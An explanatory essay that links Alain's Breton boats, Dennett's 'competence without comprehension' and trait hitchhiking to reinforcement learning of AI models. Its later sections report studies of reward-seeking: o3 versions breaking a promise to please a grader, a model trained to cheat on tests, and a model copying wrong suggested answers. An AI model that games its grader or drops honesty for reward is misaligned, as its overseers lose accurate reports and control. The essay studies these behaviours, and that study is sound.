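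Understanding how something works makes it easier to change without spoiling it. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, includes an example from the work of Joseph Henrich. In the mid-nineteenth century, an Aboriginal people in eastern Australia got much of their food from the tough, seed-like spore cases of a fern, which they ground into flour and cooked by an elaborate recipe. Only a few of the steps, such as mixing the flour with ash, made the food digestible, and nobody knew exactly which ones. The recipe worked as long as people followed all of it. A cook who knew what the ash did could have dropped the useless steps, or looked for a substitute when there was no ash.

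Selection and design also differ in what we can infer from the result about its maker's aims. If an architect draws a gun port in the side of a ship, he almost certainly wanted a gun there. If the hulls of Groix got their fine curves the way Alain describes, the curves show that boats with them tended to come home but are no evidence that any builder wanted them. Designed objects can also mislead us, because designers make mistakes and their products have side effects, but there is at least a purpose to infer.

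### Dennett's competence without comprehension

Dennett calls good results without understanding "competence without comprehension". *Mental Evolution* describes competence as the ability to achieve a goal, such as finding food or solving an equation, and comprehension as closer to the ordinary sense of understanding, a grasp of why something works. Dennett credits Charles Darwin with showing that living things could have good designs without a designer, and Alan Turing with showing that a machine could calculate without understanding arithmetic.

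One of Dennett's illustrations sets a termite castle beside the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two have similar outlines, and Dennett thinks there are reasons for the shape of both, but only Gaudí could think about his reasons and revise them. According to the review, Dennett recommends this way of talking about reasons more than he argues for it.

Dennett used Alain's boats at least twice. In a 2013 talk in Oxford, he introduced the example as Polynesian canoes, then corrected himself, since Alain was writing about Breton fishing boats. Dennett said the builders may have theories about hulls that speed up the improvement a little, but the boats get better even if the theories are wrong. He also quotes Alain, by way of Rogers and Ehrlich, in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), as Edward Lee notes in "Top Down Intelligent Design", an essay on the website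 for Lee's book about technology, *Plato and the Nerd*.

In the talk, Dennett treated comprehension as a matter of degree. He drew a cube whose three axes were comprehension, how local or global the control is, and how random or directed the search is. Blind trial and error is in one corner, and designers like Gaudí are in the opposite one. Real Breton boatbuilders, who deliberately altered their templates, belong somewhere between them.

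### Traits that spread by accident

A trait that has spread may not have done anything useful, though people tend to assume it did. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a child's toy that sorts balls by size. The holes get smaller from one level to the next, so when the child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because they got there by being small.

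The blue rails spread along with the sound hulls, so there was selection of blue rails but selection for soundness. A shipwright could check this by painting some sound boats' rails red and some poor boats' rails blue. If the losses stayed the same, the colour had no effect.

Animal breeding mixes selection with design. The breeder has an aim and decides which animals reproduce, but need not understand heredity, and so may get results he did not intend. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. A visitor who assumed that Belyaev had wanted all these traits would be right only about the tameness. Darwin had warned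 that a breeder who augments one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure".

Results bias, the copying of whatever seems to work better, is another mixed case. The Groix owners who ordered dundees for their speed had an aim, but they did not need to know why the boats were fast. They would also have copied any useless feature the fast boats happened to share. But people who copy one another this way can achieve more than any of them understands. According to *The cultural evolution of technology*, cultural evolution lets populations solve problems that are much too hard for individuals.

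### How far training resembles the sea

Training an AI model automatically adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure. It most resembles Alain's sea in reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers, a grader (usually an automated process) scores them, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. The grader corresponds to the sea, and the answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Individual boats survive the sea, but training keeps the tendency to produce high-scoring kinds of answer rather than the answers themselves.

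*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a more literal version, in which a training loop runs many instances of one model, keeps those whose actions earned a reward for the next round and drops the rest. The paper represents the environment by how often each action earns a reward in each situation, which leaves out who does the judging and by what criteria. Developers may set up an environment in which an automated scorer checks only whether the model completed the task, so that people design the environment, the counterpart of Alain's sea, but do not judge the instances themselves.

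The usual method of adjustment, gradient descent, has no counterpart in Alain's column. The introductory article *Gradient Descent* compares it to finding the quickest way down a mountain when you can't see much beyond your feet. Suppose a model has one internal number, x, and its error is (x − 3)². At x = 0 the error is 9 and the slope is −6, so the error falls as x rises. Raising x by a tenth of the slope's size, to 0.6, cuts the error to 5.76. The slope gives the direction of the step, so there is no need to compare a second model or try a step in the wrong direction. A large model has billions of such numbers, and training computes the slope for all of them together.

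By contrast, Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard* describes finding a good tic-tac-toe strategy by changing a handful of moves at random until the new strategy beats the old one, then repeating the process. This is much closer to Alain's account of boats, because only the results of play determine which changes are kept.

Reinforcement learning usually relies on gradient descent but reintroduces some comparison between variants, because a score alone does not show how to improve an answer. One common method samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely.

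Soubki and colleagues treat the possible answers as a population in which each answer's share is its probability. They derive the change in the average level of a trait, T, over one training step:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω × Δs)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation again, with ω in place of a boat's relative fitness, w/w̄. An answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so for traits like flattery Δs is zero and only the selection term remains, as when boats are copied exactly.

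The equation holds for any shift of probability among existing answers, so it is not evidence that training works like the sea. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism and do not claim that it forecasts a training run. But it shows how a trait that nobody rewards can spread. In a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. A trait with no effect on the reward became more common if it tended to occur in good answers and less common if it tended to occur in bad ones, just as blue rails would.

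They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In the runs where at least half the suggestions were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. In the runs where 10% or 25% were right, which is no better than chance with four options, changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on the model's answers.

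Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking because the reward did not target agreement with the suggestion. But when the suggestions are usually right, following them is a cause of correct answers. Under Sober's distinction, this means there was selection for following suggestions, even though the researchers did not mean to reward it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) resembles Alain's boats more closely than ordinary training does. People supply a starting program and an automatic test. A language model proposes changes, the system runs and scores the new versions, and programs that score well become starting points for later rounds. The system doesn't compute which changes would raise a program's score, so it has to try them. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. But the language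 model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its changes are far from random and are more like a carpenter's alterations to his templates for a client than his copying errors.

| Process | What varies | What decides which variants spread | Where new variants come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alain's boats | Hulls | The sea | Alain does not say |
| Belyaev's breeding | Foxes | The breeder | Mutation and the mixing of genes |
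| AlphaEvolve | Programs | A test that people supply | A language model's proposals |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers | A grader that people set up | The model's partly random choice of words |

Developers choose the training data and the score, and can change both when they dislike the result. In that respect they are closer to Belyaev than to the sea off Groix, where nobody chose the weather.

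The comparison with AI training is an analogy, not Alain's own claim. Lee comes closest to making it explicitly. Dennett had used a lift's control program as an example of top-down design, because an engineer anticipates everything it does. Lee accepts this for the lift but argues that larger systems, such as Wikipedia or a bank's software, came out of decades of revision and many failures. After quoting Alain, he objects that Dennett "fails to see that software and boats are not so different". Later in the essay he writes that people design the structure of a deep-learning program but "its behavior evolves". But Plato and the Nerd applies Alain's boat example to software in general and does not examine training in detail.

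### The dispute over what training produces

If training resembles selection, developers may get systems with aims they did not choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and understand the procedure that adjusts a system's numbers but not what those numbers end up doing. They compare this with the human taste for sweet food, which spread because sugar gave our ancestors energy, but later led people to invent sweeteners that provide almost none. Similarly, an AI system could acquire an aim that earns high scores in training but leads to something quite different afterwards.

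The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with evolution in several essays in 2023. He pointed out that evolution could change only the genes, which set up a brain and its built-in rewards. It could not adjust what a person had learned, most of which was lost at death. In AI training, developers repeatedly adjust the connections of the network itself, using data they have picked. Pope therefore thinks that training is more like learning within a lifetime and gives developers much finer control than evolution had over us.

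Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, matches the processes up the other way. Buckman compares training, which slowly compresses an immense amount of text into a network's numbers, to evolution, which slowly compressed an immense amount of ancestral experience into DNA. Human learning is instead compared to what a trained model picks up from the text in front of it.

Buckman's version may better describe how a model stores what it has learned, but it does not answer Pope's point about control. Training can correct a model far more often, and far more precisely, than survival could correct a brain. But that precision helps only where a wanted aim and an unwanted one receive different scores, and two aims that lead to the same answers receive the same score. Alain saw the same limit in tradition, which he gave no credit where experience could not expose its errors.

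Developers, unlike the sea, can add tasks on which the intended aim and the unwanted one lead to different answers. This may fail if the unwanted aim is to satisfy the grader, because a model with that aim will try to give whatever answer the new tasks reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of "reward-seeking" in OpenAI's model o3. They used versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding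 task, between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what someone else wanted, because a model told only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing and follow the grader's preference for their sake.

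Højmark and colleagues found a similar rise for preferences about style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, although the strength of the trend varied. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

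The late version of o3 behaved very differently depending on what it had learned about its grader, whereas a hull cannot change its shape in response to news about the weather. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares to some extent, since OpenAI presumably did not want a model whose honesty depended on the reward. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because these versions had received no safety training and the tests covered only coding. Pope could also reply that the researchers detected the problem by retraining copies of the model and comparing them, which nobody could do with the products of evolution.

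The effect may not be general, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a replication attempt that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

One possible reason is the variety of the training. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 chances of reinforcement, while the habit of working out what the grader wants could get all 1,000. With a hundred kinds of task, the trick gets only ten chances and the habit still gets 1,000. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability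 requires about the same multiple of extra variety for reward-seeking to win. If real training works the same way, o3 and Olmo 3 may differ because OpenAI trained o3 on a wider range of tasks, but OpenAI has not published enough about that training for outsiders to check.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.
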